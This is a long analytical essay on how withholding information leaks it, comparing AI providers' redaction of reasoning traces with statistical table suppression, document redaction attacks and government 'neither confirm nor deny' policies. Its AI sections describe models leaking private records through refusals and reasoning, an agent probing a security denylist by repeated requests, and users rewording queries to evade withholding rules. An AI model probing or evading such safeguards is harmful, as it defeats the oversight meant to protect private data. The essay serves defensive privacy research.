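Language models can leak information through denials much as the database auditors did. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, gave models invented records about three people and told them to disclose each person's data only to that person. In one test, the logged-in user asked whether someone else had a psychiatric diagnosis. With reasoning turned on, the model Qwen3 32B refused to answer for 75% of the people who had a diagnosis and 25% of those who did not. For most of the people without one, it answered "no". A user who saw a refusal could therefore triple their estimate of the odds that the person had a diagnosis. The model had checked the diagnosis in its reasoning before it refused, and Otroshi Shahreza compares the result to denials in query auditing.

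That experiment was about refusing to answer, and Kenthapadi and colleagues wrote about databases. Applying their definition to hidden reasoning is an argument by analogy, not a published theorem, but the proof carries over directly, with the trace in place of the database and the withholding rule in place of the auditor. The rule is simulatable if a program given only the user's queries and what the system has shown that user could reproduce every decision to show or hide a trace.

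A withholding rule that reveals nothing can depend on the current query, the earlier queries and answers, and any reasoning traces the user has already seen. It can also depend on the current answer, if the user gets that answer whether or not the reasoning is withheld. For example, a rule that hides the reasoning on every question containing the word "fertilizer" reveals nothing, and a provider could apply it before the model starts to reason.

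A rule that depends on the hidden trace generally leaks information because the user cannot predict its decisions, as happened with the rule for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A rule also leaks information if it depends on traces it hid earlier in the conversation, other people's queries or private files that the model consulted. Filters that stop a model from repeating its training data have the same problem, because they have to check that data and the attacker cannot see it. Debenedetti and colleagues found that such a filter can allow near-perfect membership inference, meaning that an attacker can tell almost every time whether a given text was in the training data.

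*Trident* (2026), a design for AI agents, contains a similar test. An isolated model reads private data on behalf of a planning model, and a monitor controls what the planning model sees. A query to the isolated model counts as leaking nothing only if the trusted inputs, the public query and fixed randomness determine everything visible in the reply. For other queries, the monitor reserves an amount for possible leakage before the isolated model runs, since even the status of a reply can carry information.

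### When the danger appears only in the trace

A rule that doesn't use the trace will miss some dangerous traces, but sometimes the query alone is enough to signal the danger. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, someone asks how to get around drug detection. The model refuses, but its trace sets out detailed strategies. A rule based only on the query could have withheld that trace.

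Other traces contain secrets that the query gave no reason to expect. Otroshi Shahreza found that when users asked for protected records, 3% to 49% of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer, depending on the model. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce the leaks that appeared only there.

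The provider can do what Angerona does and withhold the trace whenever any plausible trace for that query would be dangerous. It could run the model on the query many times to see which traces come up, or train a classifier to predict dangerous traces from queries alone. It would then hide or show the real trace without looking at it.

These predictions must not use private information either. If the provider of the office assistant runs its trials with the real personnel files, the trials will produce sensitive traces only for colleagues who have something sensitive on file, and the decision to withhold will still reveal who they are. The provider has to use invented files instead. Since any colleague's file might contain a disciplinary record, it will then hide the reasoning on every question about a colleague. For a model like Olmo 3 7B Think, it would have to hide the reasoning on every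 query as long as the model had access to private records.

A language model could in principle produce almost any text in response to any query, so a provider has to decide how likely a dangerous trace must be before it counts as plausible. Suppose, hypothetically, that a provider handles 10,000 queries of these kinds:

| Subject of the query | Queries | Dangerous traces |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives and poisons | 200 | 120 |
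| Other chemistry and farming | 1,800 | 36 |
| Everything else | 8,000 | 4 |

It could choose among these rules:

| Rule | Traces withheld | Withheld needlessly | Dangerous traces shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read each trace and withhold the dangerous ones | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold on explosives and poisons | 200 | 80 | 40 |
| Withhold on all chemistry and farming | 2,000 | 1,844 | 4 |
| Withhold on every query | 10,000 | 9,840 | 0 |

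The rule based on checking each trace looks best in the table, but each of its notices reveals that the trace was dangerous. For someone with a farming question, a notice raises the probability that the trace was dangerous from 2% to 100%. If the provider instead withholds reasoning on all chemistry and farming questions, the same person sees the same notice and has no reason to change the 2% estimate. However, everyone else who asks about these subjects loses the reasoning too. Compared with withholding only on explosives and poisons, the wider rule hides 36 more dangerous traces and 1,764 more harmless ones, or 49 harmless traces for each dangerous one.

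The wider rule still shows four dangerous traces. The provider could add a filter that reads the remaining traces and hides those four, but the combined rule would no longer be simulatable, and anyone who saw a notice on an unrelated question would know that the trace was dangerous. That leak is probably worth accepting for instructions on making a weapon, since the alternative is to show them. It is harder to justify for the office assistant, where most of the secret may be that a colleague's file contains something sensitive.

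### Observers can still learn the rule

The guarantee covers the hidden content and assumes that the observer already knows the rule. An observer who doesn't know the rule can learn it from the decisions. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) describes an AI agent that tries to read a protected system file. The security software denies the request because the file's path matches a sensitive pattern. Chinaei argues that if the reason given is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent can infer that the file exists.

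That inference depends on the order of the checks. If the software looks for the file first, the agent is right. If it only checks the path against its list, it would also deny a request for a listed file that doesn't exist, so the agent learns only that the path is on the list. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a related precaution for agents with long-term memory. Its design separates what the system finds internally from the status message it may show a particular recipient.

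Even with the safer order, an agent that tries many paths can gradually work out what is on the list. Chinaei calls this multi-probe fingerprinting. Users who worked out the "fertilizer" rule this way would learn nothing about the traces already hidden, but they could word their questions to avoid triggering the rule. The provider would then show more dangerous traces than it had planned for.

Keeping the rule secret is a weaker protection than making it simulatable. In *Preventing Inferences through Data Dependencies on Sensitive Data*, Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give an example in which a database hides the state where an employee named Bobby lives. Another employee, Danny, has the same zip code and a visible state, so the system also hides Danny's zip code to prevent anyone from working out Bobby's state by comparing their records. But someone who knows why Danny's zip code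 is missing can conclude that it matches Bobby's, and then read Bobby's state from Danny's record. Pappachan and colleagues therefore assume that users do not know which values the policy protects.

Sometimes the withholding rule itself contains the secret, as with the company's list of employees under investigation. To keep the list secret, the company would have to hide the AI's reasoning on questions about any employee.

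## Recovering a redacted passage from its surroundings

A provider can redact part of a reasoning trace and leave the rest readable, as Anthropic sometimes did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's redacted_thinking blocks. An observer can then see that something is missing and may be able to infer what it was from the text on either side. Statistical agencies have dealt with a simpler form of this problem for decades. They withhold confidential numbers from the tables they publish, but readers can sometimes work out those numbers from the ones that remain.

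### Hidden numbers in a table

Suppose an agency publishes a count of people with a certain illness in two villages:

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North village | 3 | 17 | 20 |
| South village | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 15 | 45 | 60 |

Small counts are risky because neighbors may be able to identify the people counted. According to *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, a primer on the practices of US federal agencies, some agencies treat a count as sensitive if it covers fewer than five people, and others use a limit of three. With a limit of five, the agency has to hide the 3. Hiding a number because it is itself sensitive is called primary suppression.

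Hiding only the 3 doesn't protect it, because 20 − 17 = 3. If the agency also hides the 17, a reader can work out the 3 from the first column (15 − 12). If it hides the 12 as well, the reader can work out the 17 from the second column (45 − 28) and then the 3 from the first row. The agency has to hide all four inner numbers. The 17, 12 and 28 are complementary suppressions, harmless numbers that the agency hides only because they would reveal the sensitive one.

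When all four counts are hidden, the reader still has the totals. If the north village has x ill people, the other three counts must be 20 − x, 15 − x and 25 + x. No count can be negative, so x lies between 0 and 15.

How well the same pattern protects a table depends on the numbers in it. *Vulnerability of Complementary Cell Suppression to Intruder Attack* (Cox, 2009) gives a rule for four hidden cells like these. The sensitive number can rise by at most the smaller of the two hidden numbers that share its row or column, here 12. It can fall by at most the smaller of its own value and the number diagonally opposite, here 3. If the south village had only 1 ill person instead of 12, the range would be 0 to 4.

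Larger tables are harder to protect. The primer has an example with 16 inner counts, six of them sensitive. One plausible pattern hides nine counts, with at least two in every row and column. But a reader who adds two of the rows and subtracts two of the columns finds that one of the sensitive counts is exactly 1. Hiding a different nine counts is safe, though the agency still publishes only seven of the 16. Cox warns agencies not to choose the cells by hand and recommends mathematical programming, which can calculate the range of possible values that each pattern leaves for every hidden count.

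### When the observer knows the rule

The range is 0 to 15 only if the reader doesn't know why the agency hid anything. A reader who knows that the agency hides counts only when at least one of them is below five can narrow it. If the north village had between 5 and 10 ill people, all four counts would be 5 or more and the agency would have published them, so the reader can rule out six of the 16 possible values. If the agency also used different symbols for primary and complementary suppressions, the reader would know which count was sensitive, and the range would shrink to 0 to 4.

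Cox describes a similar problem with business data. Suppose a hidden sales figure comes from a single company, and the published totals put it between $50 million and $200 million. Suppose also that a reader knows the agency accepts a range only if both ends are at least 20% away from the true figure. The reader can then work out that the true figure is at least $62.5 million and at most about $167 million. Cox advises agencies to keep the percentage secret, but shows that someone with many published tables could estimate it. Publishing a range that extends exactly 20% either side of the true figure would reveal the true figure, because it is the midpoint.

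Wong, Fu and colleagues (2007) named this kind of inference a "minimality attack" in *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing*. The attacker uses the knowledge that a publisher hid no more than necessary. Wong and colleagues observed that all methods of anonymizing data known at the time tried to lose as little information as possible, and that attackers could exploit this.

In their example, a publisher releases medical records without names but with some personal details, such as month of birth, postcode and sex. To protect patients, it requires that at most half of the people with the same details have HIV. If a group exceeds this limit, the publisher makes the details vaguer so that the group merges with another. The published table shows a merged group of seven people, two of whom have HIV. From the table alone, each of the seven appears to have a 2 in 7 chance of being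 infected.

An observer also has a public list, such as a voter roll, with the exact details of all seven. Two of them, Andre and Kim, share one set of details and the other five share another. The observer can reason as follows:

- The publisher merged the groups, so one of them must have broken the limit.
- It can't have been the group of five. Even if both HIV cases were in it, only 40% of the group would be infected.
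- It must have been Andre and Kim's group, and more than half of two people is both of them.

The observer's estimate for Andre and Kim rises from 29% to 100%, although the published table satisfies the publisher's own privacy standard.

Wong and colleagues' remedy begins with an older method that forms groups of a minimum size without using anyone's diagnosis. The grouping therefore reveals nothing about who is ill, for the same reason that a simulatable rule's refusals reveal nothing. *Transparent Anonymization* (2010) objected that Wong and colleagues' techniques deal only with minimality attacks, and that someone who knows the method can easily devise others. *Minimizing minimality and maximizing utility* (Cormode, Li and colleagues, 2010) reports that researchers had by then demonstrated minimality attacks on a variety of anonymization methods.

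### Blacked-out words in documents

The width of the gap left by a blacked-out word can help identify it, as can the need for the sentence to make sense. In April 2004, the US government released an intelligence memo to President Bush with some of the words blacked out. One sentence said that an Egyptian Islamic Jihad operative had told a "service" about a planned attack, but the country or organization the service belonged to was blacked out. David Naccache, a cryptographer, saw the memo on television and gave it as a puzzle to Claire Whelan, a graduate student, who solved it in under a week.

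Markoff (2004), in *Illuminating Blacked-Out Words*, and Butler (2004), in *US intelligence exposed as student decodes Iraq memo*, reported how they did it. The page had gone through a copier at an angle of about half a degree, so they first straightened the image. They identified the typeface as Arial, measured the gap, and had a computer work out the width of every word in a dictionary. The search went as follows:

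| Test | Words left |
|---|---|
| Within three pixels of the width of the gap | 1,530 |
| Grammatical in the sentence | 346 |
| Plausible to a human reader | 7 |

The seven words were Ugandan, Ukrainian, Egyptian, uninvited, incursive, indebted and unofficial. Naccache and Whelan chose "Egyptian" because they thought Uganda and Ukraine were less likely to have had such information. This choice required a judgment about intelligence services as well as the measurements. They analyzed a Defense Department memo in a similar way and concluded that South Korea was the country most likely to have helped Iraq convert civilian helicopters for military use.

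Naccache said the technique worked reasonably well on single words, but that gaps of more than two or three words would leave too many candidates. He called whole blacked-out paragraphs "impossible to tackle". The technique also works less well with the typeface Courier, because all its letters have the same width and a gap reveals only the number of letters.

Lopresti and Spitz (2005), in *Information leakage through document redaction*, also matched words to the width of a gap in a scanned page, but by hand. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, considered that method prone to human error and automated a more precise attack on PDF files. Of the 11 popular redaction tools they tested, two drew a black box over the words but left the text underneath, where anyone could copy it. The other nine removed the text but preserved at least the approximate width of the gap.

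Some tools also preserved a less obvious clue in the positions of the remaining letters. When Microsoft Word saves a document as a PDF, it moves some letters slightly to correct errors that build up along each line. The size of each correction depends on the letters before it, so if someone later redacts a name from the PDF, the positions of the visible letters after the gap can still depend on the letters in the name.

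To measure the leak, Bland and colleagues inserted surnames into lines of text from the *New York Times*, redacted them, and checked which of 151,671 American surnames would have left exactly the same traces. They then guessed the most common surname that matched. A hidden surname has about 13.1 bits of entropy, given how common each surname is.

| Typeface | Source of the PDF | Bits leaked | Correct guesses |
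|---|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman | Software that does not shift letters | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman | Word 2007 to 2016 | 10.8 | 59% |
| Calibri | Word 2007 to 2016 | 12.2 | 81% |

In Courier, the gap leaked only 2.7 bits.

The attack was less successful on real documents. Bland and colleagues found 778 vulnerable redactions of names and nationalities in US government files, including 711 in documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. The attack narrowed only three of them to a single name, and the median number of names left was 494. It did better on nine hidden nationalities, identifying five of them uniquely, because there were only 509 possibilities. Bland and colleagues say their attack is best understood as a way to rule out candidates. It would be more dangerous if the attacker already had a short list, such as the staff of one company.

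They recommend replacing the sensitive words with a meaningless string in the original document before converting it to PDF. Otherwise, they recommend redacting the whole line, or at least several of the surrounding words, though this won't help if a language model can easily guess the extra words. Both measures can conflict with legal rules about altering or withholding records. In 2004, experts on the Freedom of Information Act told Markoff that agencies might use Naccache and Whelan's technique as an excuse to withhold more.

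Language models now make it easier to guess hidden words from context alone. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) tests redactions by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to restore the missing words and counting how many it gets right. *Towards Quantifying The Privacy Of Redacted Text* (2024) uses a neural network to produce complete versions of a redacted text. The more different versions it finds that fit, the better the redaction protects the original.

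These methods matter for reasoning traces, where a redaction marker does not necessarily reveal the width of the missing text. Naccache and Whelan needed the width to narrow the candidates to 1,530 words, but they used the rest of the sentence to eliminate all but seven of those.

### A gap in a reasoning trace

No published experiment appears to have tested how well people or models can restore passages that a provider redacted from a reasoning trace. Two studies of reasoning with missing parts come close, but neither was about secrecy.

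*Mind the Gap* (2025) removed one to three steps from worked solutions to math problems and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find and fill the gaps. The trained model found about 78% of the gaps, while a general-purpose model ten times as large found about a third. An observer of a redacted trace would not need to find the gap, because the redaction marker shows where it is. When the trained model filled gaps in another set of solutions, a separate scoring model gave 84% of its steps at least 0.9 out of 1. However, the scores measured whether the new steps were good reasoning, and a good step may differ from the original. Math also makes recovery easier, because the steps before and after a gap often leave few possibilities for what comes between them.

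The other study suggests that hiding a secret in only one of the places it appears is often not enough. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Hide to Guide*, trained a small model on math problems and let it see a stronger model's reasoning traces while it practiced. The small model could copy answers from the traces instead of learning to solve the problems, so it did worse on later tests, averaging 41.0% after training with the full traces compared with 47.6% after ordinary training.

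Liu and colleagues then hid different parts of the traces. Hiding only the final answer raised the score to 43.2%, hiding the answer wherever it appeared raised it to 48.0%, and hiding every number raised it to 50.3%. The likely explanation is that the traces repeated the answer, or gave intermediate values that led to it, so the model could still copy it when only the last line was missing. Hiding the same amount of text at random gave scores of about 39%, worse than hiding nothing, so which parts were missing mattered more than how many, as with the table of 16 counts.

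### A worked example

Suppose a school volunteer asks an AI assistant to order as many chairs as the hall can hold and the school can afford. The assistant can see the school's accounts, but the budget is confidential. It orders 11 blue chairs, after reasoning as follows:

1. The hall has room for 30 chairs.
2. Each chair costs $40, and delivery costs $60 per order.
3. The furniture budget is $510.
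4. After delivery, that leaves $450.
5. $450 buys 11 chairs, with $10 left over.
6. Eleven is fewer than 30, so the limit is the budget and not the hall.
7. Blue and gray are both in stock, and blue matches the curtains.

The provider redacts step 3 and shows the rest. The gap comes after the prices and before a subtraction, where a budget would naturally go, so its position already suggests what is missing. If the marker shows that the gap is one short sentence, a budget is even more likely. Step 4 refers back to the hidden figure, so a reader can work out the exact amount by adding $450 and $60 for delivery to get $510.

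Redacting step 4 as well does not hide the budget. Step 5 still contains the figure $450, which can't be the whole budget because 11 chairs and delivery cost $500. It must be what remained after paying for delivery, so a reader can again work out that the budget was $510.

If the provider redacts step 5 too, the exact figure is gone, but a reader can still learn from step 6 that the budget was the limit. The school could afford 11 chairs, which cost $500 with delivery, but not 12, which would have cost $540, so the budget is between $500 and $539 in whole dollars. Redacting step 6 as well leaves the same range, because step 1 shows that the hall had room for more chairs, and the budget is then the only remaining explanation for stopping at 11.

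To hide that explanation, the provider must redact step 1 as well, although it contains nothing about money. The volunteer then can't tell whether the school ran out of money or space, and knows only that the budget is at least $500.

| Steps redacted | What the volunteer can infer about the budget | Steps still visible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Exactly $510 | 6 of 7 |
| 3 and 4 | Exactly $510 | 5 of 7 |
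| 3 to 5 | $500 to $539 | 4 of 7 |
| 3 to 6 | $500 to $539 | 3 of 7 |
| 3 to 7 | $500 to $539 | 2 of 7 |
| 1 and 3 to 6 | At least $500 | 2 of 7 |

In this example, step 3 is the primary redaction and steps 1, 4, 5 and 6 are complementary redactions. Only the prices and the choice of color remain. The provider could more simply cut everything from step 3 onward, but that would also leave two steps and would give the volunteer a narrower range.

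### The limits of complementary redaction

Even the best pattern in the chair example fails against a minimality attack, in which the volunteer exploits knowing that the provider redacts as little as possible. If the hall had limited the order, the provider could have left in the steps showing this, because they would have revealed no more about the budget than the order itself. The volunteer sees no reason for stopping at 11, concludes that the missing reason was the budget, and again narrows the budget to a range of $500 to $539.

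The provider can prevent this leak by redacting the same kinds of steps on every order, whether money or space was the limit. Users whose orders were limited only by space then lose an explanation that would have been harmless to show.

Redacting the trace also can't hide what the answer reveals. The volunteer knows that the school is buying 11 chairs and can look up the prices, so they can infer that the budget is at least $500 even if the provider hides the whole trace. Outside knowledge can undo other redactions too, since a volunteer who measures the hall doesn't need step 1.

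How much of a trace survives redaction depends on how early the secret appears and how much of the later reasoning uses it. Redacting a fact that the model mentions once, near the end, may remove only a sentence, while redacting one that shapes the whole plan can remove most of the trace. *RedacBench* (2026) tested eleven language models on redacting ordinary documents and found that, for every combination of model and method, more secure redaction left the text less useful.

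A provider would also find it hard to check that it had redacted enough. An agency can calculate the range for each hidden number because the rows and columns of a table must add up exactly. A provider can't do this for a trace, because no one has written equations for how its steps depend on each other. The provider could ask a language model to guess the missing passages, but a failed guess would show only that this model could not recover them with this prompt, and another observer might know more.

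Statistical agencies can avoid gaps by publishing altered numbers. In the primer's example with 16 counts, the agency can round each count to a multiple of five, choosing whether to round up or down so that the rows and columns still add up. Readers then get all 16 counts, each within four of the true value.

*REDaCT* (2026) does something comparable with reasoning traces to make a model behave as if it had forgotten certain material. A detector checks each sentence of the trace. If it finds a leak, the system keeps the text before the first leaking sentence and has the model rewrite the rest, with a correction that steers it away from the material. The model also writes a new answer. This replaces any later steps that depend on the secret and leaves no gap for an observer to fill, but it can also change the answer. An assistant that had to plan the chair order without using the budget might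 order 30 chairs that the school could not afford.

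## Neither confirm nor deny in government secrecy

Releasing a document reveals that it exists, even if every page is blacked out. When a document's existence is itself secret, government agencies refuse to say whether they have any records.

*“Neither Confirm Nor Deny” Before the Glomar Explorer* (Langbart, 2024) recounts how the CIA used a ship called the Glomar Explorer in the early 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from 16,500 feet down in the Pacific. The ship supposedly belonged to the businessman Howard Hughes and had nothing to do with the government. The story leaked after a burglary at Hughes's office, and a journalist requested records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets the public ask for US government documents.

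The CIA could not truthfully say that it had no records, and saying that it had records but could not release them would have confirmed its connection to the ship. According to the US National Archives' Office of Government Information Services (2024), the CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny the existence of the information requested", and added that any such information would be classified. Lawyers now call this a Glomar response.

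The journalist sued, and in *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976) the appeals court observed that a judge reviewing such a reply has no documents to examine, only the agency's sworn statements explaining its refusal. The court sent the case back because the lower court had considered secret statements without first making the CIA explain as much as it could in public. The new Carter administration abandoned the position in 1977, but the Glomar response survived as a legal doctrine even though it had failed to keep the ship's secret.

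### Why agencies must also give the reply when they have nothing

The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates Britain's freedom of information law, explains the equivalent reply in *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*. In one example, a man asked the Department for Work and Pensions about surveillance of him. The department said it held some information but would not provide it. A tribunal found that the department should have refused to confirm or deny, because the man had learned something about himself from the admission alone.

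Refusing to confirm or deny that records exist protects the secret only if an agency gives the same reply when it has no records. Suppose a security agency receives requests for its files on 100 named people. It has files on five of them, and the requesters know that number but not the names.

| Agency's policy | People who get the "neither" reply | Chance that one of them has a file |
|---|---|---|
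| Says "no file" whenever that is true | 5 | 100% |
| Says "no file" for 60 people and "neither" for the rest | 40 | 12.5% |
| Says "neither" for everyone | 100 | 5% |

All 60 denials under the second policy are true, but each denial shifts suspicion onto the people who did not receive one.

British judges used this argument to justify the government's policy on informers. In 2003, Freddie Scappaticci went to court in Northern Ireland to make the government deny that he had been its agent. He lost. *In the matter of an application by the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland* (Lord Sales and Lord Stephens, 2025), a UK Supreme Court judgment, quotes the reasons. Confirming that someone is an agent could get him killed. Denying it could endanger another person whom terrorists already suspect. Most important, once the government has denied it for one person, a refusal to comment on the next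 suggests that he is an agent. Denying it for everyone would not work, because nobody would believe the denials.

For example, if a paramilitary group is sure that one of four members is informing, and the government truthfully clears one of them, the chance that each of the others is the informer rises from 25% to 33%. Two more truthful denials would identify the informer.

An agency also has to keep the contents of its files from influencing when it refuses to confirm or deny. British law often requires it to weigh the public interest in confirming or denying against the public interest in staying silent. The ICO warns authorities not to consider the content of the information at this stage, partly because their arguments could reveal whether they hold it. In one case, a tribunal rejected the Cabinet Office's refusal because the office had based its argument on the harm of releasing Cabinet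 discussions. The ICO's advice resembles a simulatable rule, because an agency that follows it considers only the request and what a "yes" or a "no" would reveal.

Authorities therefore need to choose in advance which categories of request might call for a refusal to confirm or deny. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) suggests that a financial regulator could safely confirm that it holds complaints about banks from the past six months, but might need to refuse to confirm or deny holding complaints about one branch from the past month. The ICO recommends a published policy for each sensitive category, and says that authorities should not use the refusal as a blanket response.

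US law also allows agencies to treat a few kinds of law enforcement and intelligence records as outside FOIA altogether and tell requesters that no responsive records exist. According to Justice Department guidance on these exclusions, agencies that might use them have to phrase their replies consistently. Otherwise, a requester could compare the wording of two letters and tell which one involved an exclusion. An exclusion protects the secret better than a Glomar response because the requester gets no sign that anything is missing, but it also leaves the requester with no obvious refusal to challenge.

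### When the agency has already confirmed it

In January 2010, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records on the use of drones to kill targeted individuals. The CIA gave a Glomar response, arguing that admitting it had any records would show that it was involved in drone strikes or at least had an "intelligence interest" in them.

In March 2013, an appeals court ruled that the CIA could no longer refuse to say whether it had records on drone strikes. President Obama had already discussed the strikes in a live online forum, his counterterrorism adviser had described how officials used intelligence to plan them, and a CIA director had assured an audience that they were very precise. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Chief Judge Garland (2013) wrote that it was no longer logical or plausible to claim that the CIA's interest in the strikes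 was a secret. The court declined to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible". But the ACLU won only an answer to whether records existed. According to the Justice Department's summary, the case then went back to the lower court for the CIA to describe the kinds of documents it had.

A leak does not have the same legal effect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, had asked the National Security Agency about its reported partnership with Google. In *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013), EPIC contrasts the drone ruling with its own defeat, in which widespread news reports did not count as acknowledgement by the agency. A British tribunal took the same view of a request for police files on a far-right party, even though former officers had talked on a BBC program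 about infiltrating it.

A reasonable argument for this distinction is that news reports can be wrong, so an observer usually learns something new from official confirmation. An observer who was already 60% sure learns a lot, while one who was 99% sure learns very little. Courts do not calculate these probabilities, and a rule that ignores all unofficial evidence will sometimes protect a secret that hardly anyone still doubts.

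MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, broke its policy of neither confirming nor denying and then told the courts that it had kept to it. In 2022, the government sought an injunction to stop the BBC from naming X, an informer whom the BBC accused of abusing two partners. A senior MI5 officer testified that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied to the BBC that X was its agent. But in June 2020, MI5's head of communications had told a BBC reporter, with MI5's authorization, that X was an agent, according to the press summary of the Divisional Court's *HM Attorney General v BBC* (2025).

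The court found out only because the reporter later came across notes and recordings of the conversations. The government kept to the policy until shortly before a hearing in June 2025, long after MI5 had admitted that the evidence was wrong. The court pointed out that this cast formal doubt on the reporter, who was telling the truth. A report in July 2026 blamed "systemic failures" for missed chances to correct the error, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026). The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) reports that the High Court decided against contempt proceedings that November.

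The government also makes deliberate exceptions. *Legacy Issues* (Deb, Murray and Tan, 2025) notes that it has lifted the policy for Brian Nelson, an army informer among loyalist paramilitaries, but not for "Stakeknife", an agent whom the police investigation Operation Kenova wanted to name. Kenova's *Final Report* supports the policy in general but opposes applying it without exception. Confirming that one person was an agent does not throw suspicion on others the way a denial does. The Supreme Court was concerned that an informer elsewhere in the world might hear about a disclosure, conclude that the British state was careless with its sources and stop talking.

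### The mosaic argument

Agencies sometimes withhold information that is harmless by itself because someone could combine it with other information. Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, describes this "mosaic theory" as a basic precept of intelligence gathering, which holds that separate items of little or no use can become valuable together. For example, someone with a flight schedule, a hotel bill and a staff list could work out who attended a secret meeting.

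The mosaic theory is clearly right as a description of how inference works. Glukhov and colleagues and Brown and colleagues provide evidence for it with experiments in which a weak model assembled forbidden answers from permitted ones. Jaffer, who argued the drone case for the ACLU, also writes in *The Mosaic Theory* (2010) that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact. He is concerned that governments usually offer it as an argument for secrecy.

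Pozen considers the theory "essentially valid" but objects that agencies have applied it in ways nobody can falsify. A judge testing a claim that a hotel bill is dangerous would need to know which other pieces of information an adversary has and what they would all reveal together. The agency can say that it does not know what the adversary has and cannot disclose what the pieces would reveal. Since almost any fact might be a missing piece, agencies could use the argument to justify withholding almost anything. Pozen found that they asserted it more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and argued that judges should examine such claims more closely.

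Judges have often been reluctant to question the government's assessment of the danger. US courts give substantial weight to an agency's account of it, and accept a national security justification if it appears "logical" or "plausible". British judges will normally accept a minister's assessment of the risk unless it is irrational, lacks evidence or leaves out something relevant, but they decide for themselves whether the risk outweighs the needs of justice.

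A government may refuse to release even a summary of secret files, as it did in the Supreme Court case that quoted the Scappaticci reasoning. The case concerned the 1994 murder of Liam Paul Thompson in Belfast. A coroner agreed to keep the police files secret but wanted to publish a short summary, or gist, of one folder. The police chief objected to her first version and accepted a second. The Northern Ireland Secretary opposed both, arguing that a gist could confirm or deny the involvement of informers, and the Supreme Court sided with him in December 2025.

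Deb and colleagues complain that the court called the gists highly abstract and indeterminate but never explained how something so vague could harm national security. Two of the three authors are on the board of the organization that represented Thompson's brother, but their complaint is fair. The court had seen secret evidence, so it may have had a good reason that it couldn't publish, but an outsider can't tell whether it did.

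### Two redacted copies of the same document

If the coroner had published both versions of the gist, readers could have compared them and seen what the police chief wanted to remove. Historians make the same comparison with declassified documents. Agencies often release the same document more than once, in response to different requests or from different archives, and reviewers do not always black out the same passages.

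Suppose a memo has five paragraphs. One reviewer hides the second and third, and another hides the third and fourth. Someone with both copies can read everything except the third paragraph, and knows that both reviewers thought it sensitive. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of missing a given secret, the chance that at least one copy reveals it is 19% with two copies and 41% with five.

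The passages recovered in this way are sometimes trivial. In 2003, the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published two versions of a US military intelligence profile of Augusto Pinochet, the Chilean dictator. One version hid that he drank scotch and pisco sours, which the government had already released in the other, so the comparison mainly showed how inconsistently reviewers had decided what to withhold.

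Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, started the Declassification Engine, a project to study such decisions by computer. His group matched redacted documents with fuller versions of the same text to find out what reviewers tend to hide. With enough pairs, a researcher can learn which subjects lead to redactions and better guess what is hidden in documents available only in redacted form.

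The group also tested how predictable secrecy decisions are. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016), Souza, Coelho and colleagues, including Connelly, analyzed nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. Their algorithms identified 90% of the classified cables, with fewer than 11% false positives, using features such as whether a cable dealt with international negotiations or military operations. The result shows that an observer can learn much of a withholding rule from past decisions, even when thousands of officials made them, although this does not recover the text of a hidden cable.

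Many of the algorithms' apparent mistakes were cables that officials had classified without good reason or should have classified but didn't. Such inconsistency makes the rule harder to learn, but it also produces copies of the same document with different passages hidden, so one copy can reveal what another hides.

### What too much secrecy costs

When an agency redacts many harmless passages, each redaction is less informative, for the same reason that a less accurate withholding rule leaks less. Overclassification therefore has some value as a way to prevent inference, but most of the harm it does falls on people outside the agency.

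The US government estimated that it spent about $18 billion protecting classified information in 2017. That figure includes both necessary and unnecessary secrets, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the unnecessary part. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. This was one person's impression, but he had read a lot of classified material.

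The harm to people is easier to see in individual cases. The inquest into Thompson's death opened in 1995 and had still not finished when the Supreme Court ruled 30 years later. Secrecy was only part of the reason for the delays, which the judges called "profoundly disturbing". Thompson's brother died four months before the judgment. In a statement published by the Police Service of Northern Ireland, the police chief, Jon Boutcher, criticized the government's "disproportionate and totemic" use of the policy in such cases. He believes it keeps information from families who are entitled to it.

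### How far the comparison with AI goes

A provider that hides reasoning only when it is sensitive reveals which reasoning is sensitive, just as the CIA would have revealed its agents by refusing to comment only on real ones. To avoid this, the provider has to treat every query in a category alike, as the CIA had to.

But a Glomar response withholds the whole answer, while an AI provider usually wants to hide only the reasoning and still give a useful answer. That answer can reveal some of the hidden reasoning. Even if the school's assistant refuses to discuss its reasoning for any purchase, the volunteer will still see that it ordered 11 chairs.

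AI models can also be asked far more questions than government agencies are. UK government bodies whose requests the Cabinet Office monitors received a record 94,526 information requests in 2025, according to Civil Service World's *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*. The three companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude allegedly collected about 170 times that many exchanges. The ACLU waited more than three years to learn that the CIA had to answer one question, while a user with a simple program can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon, changing one word each time.

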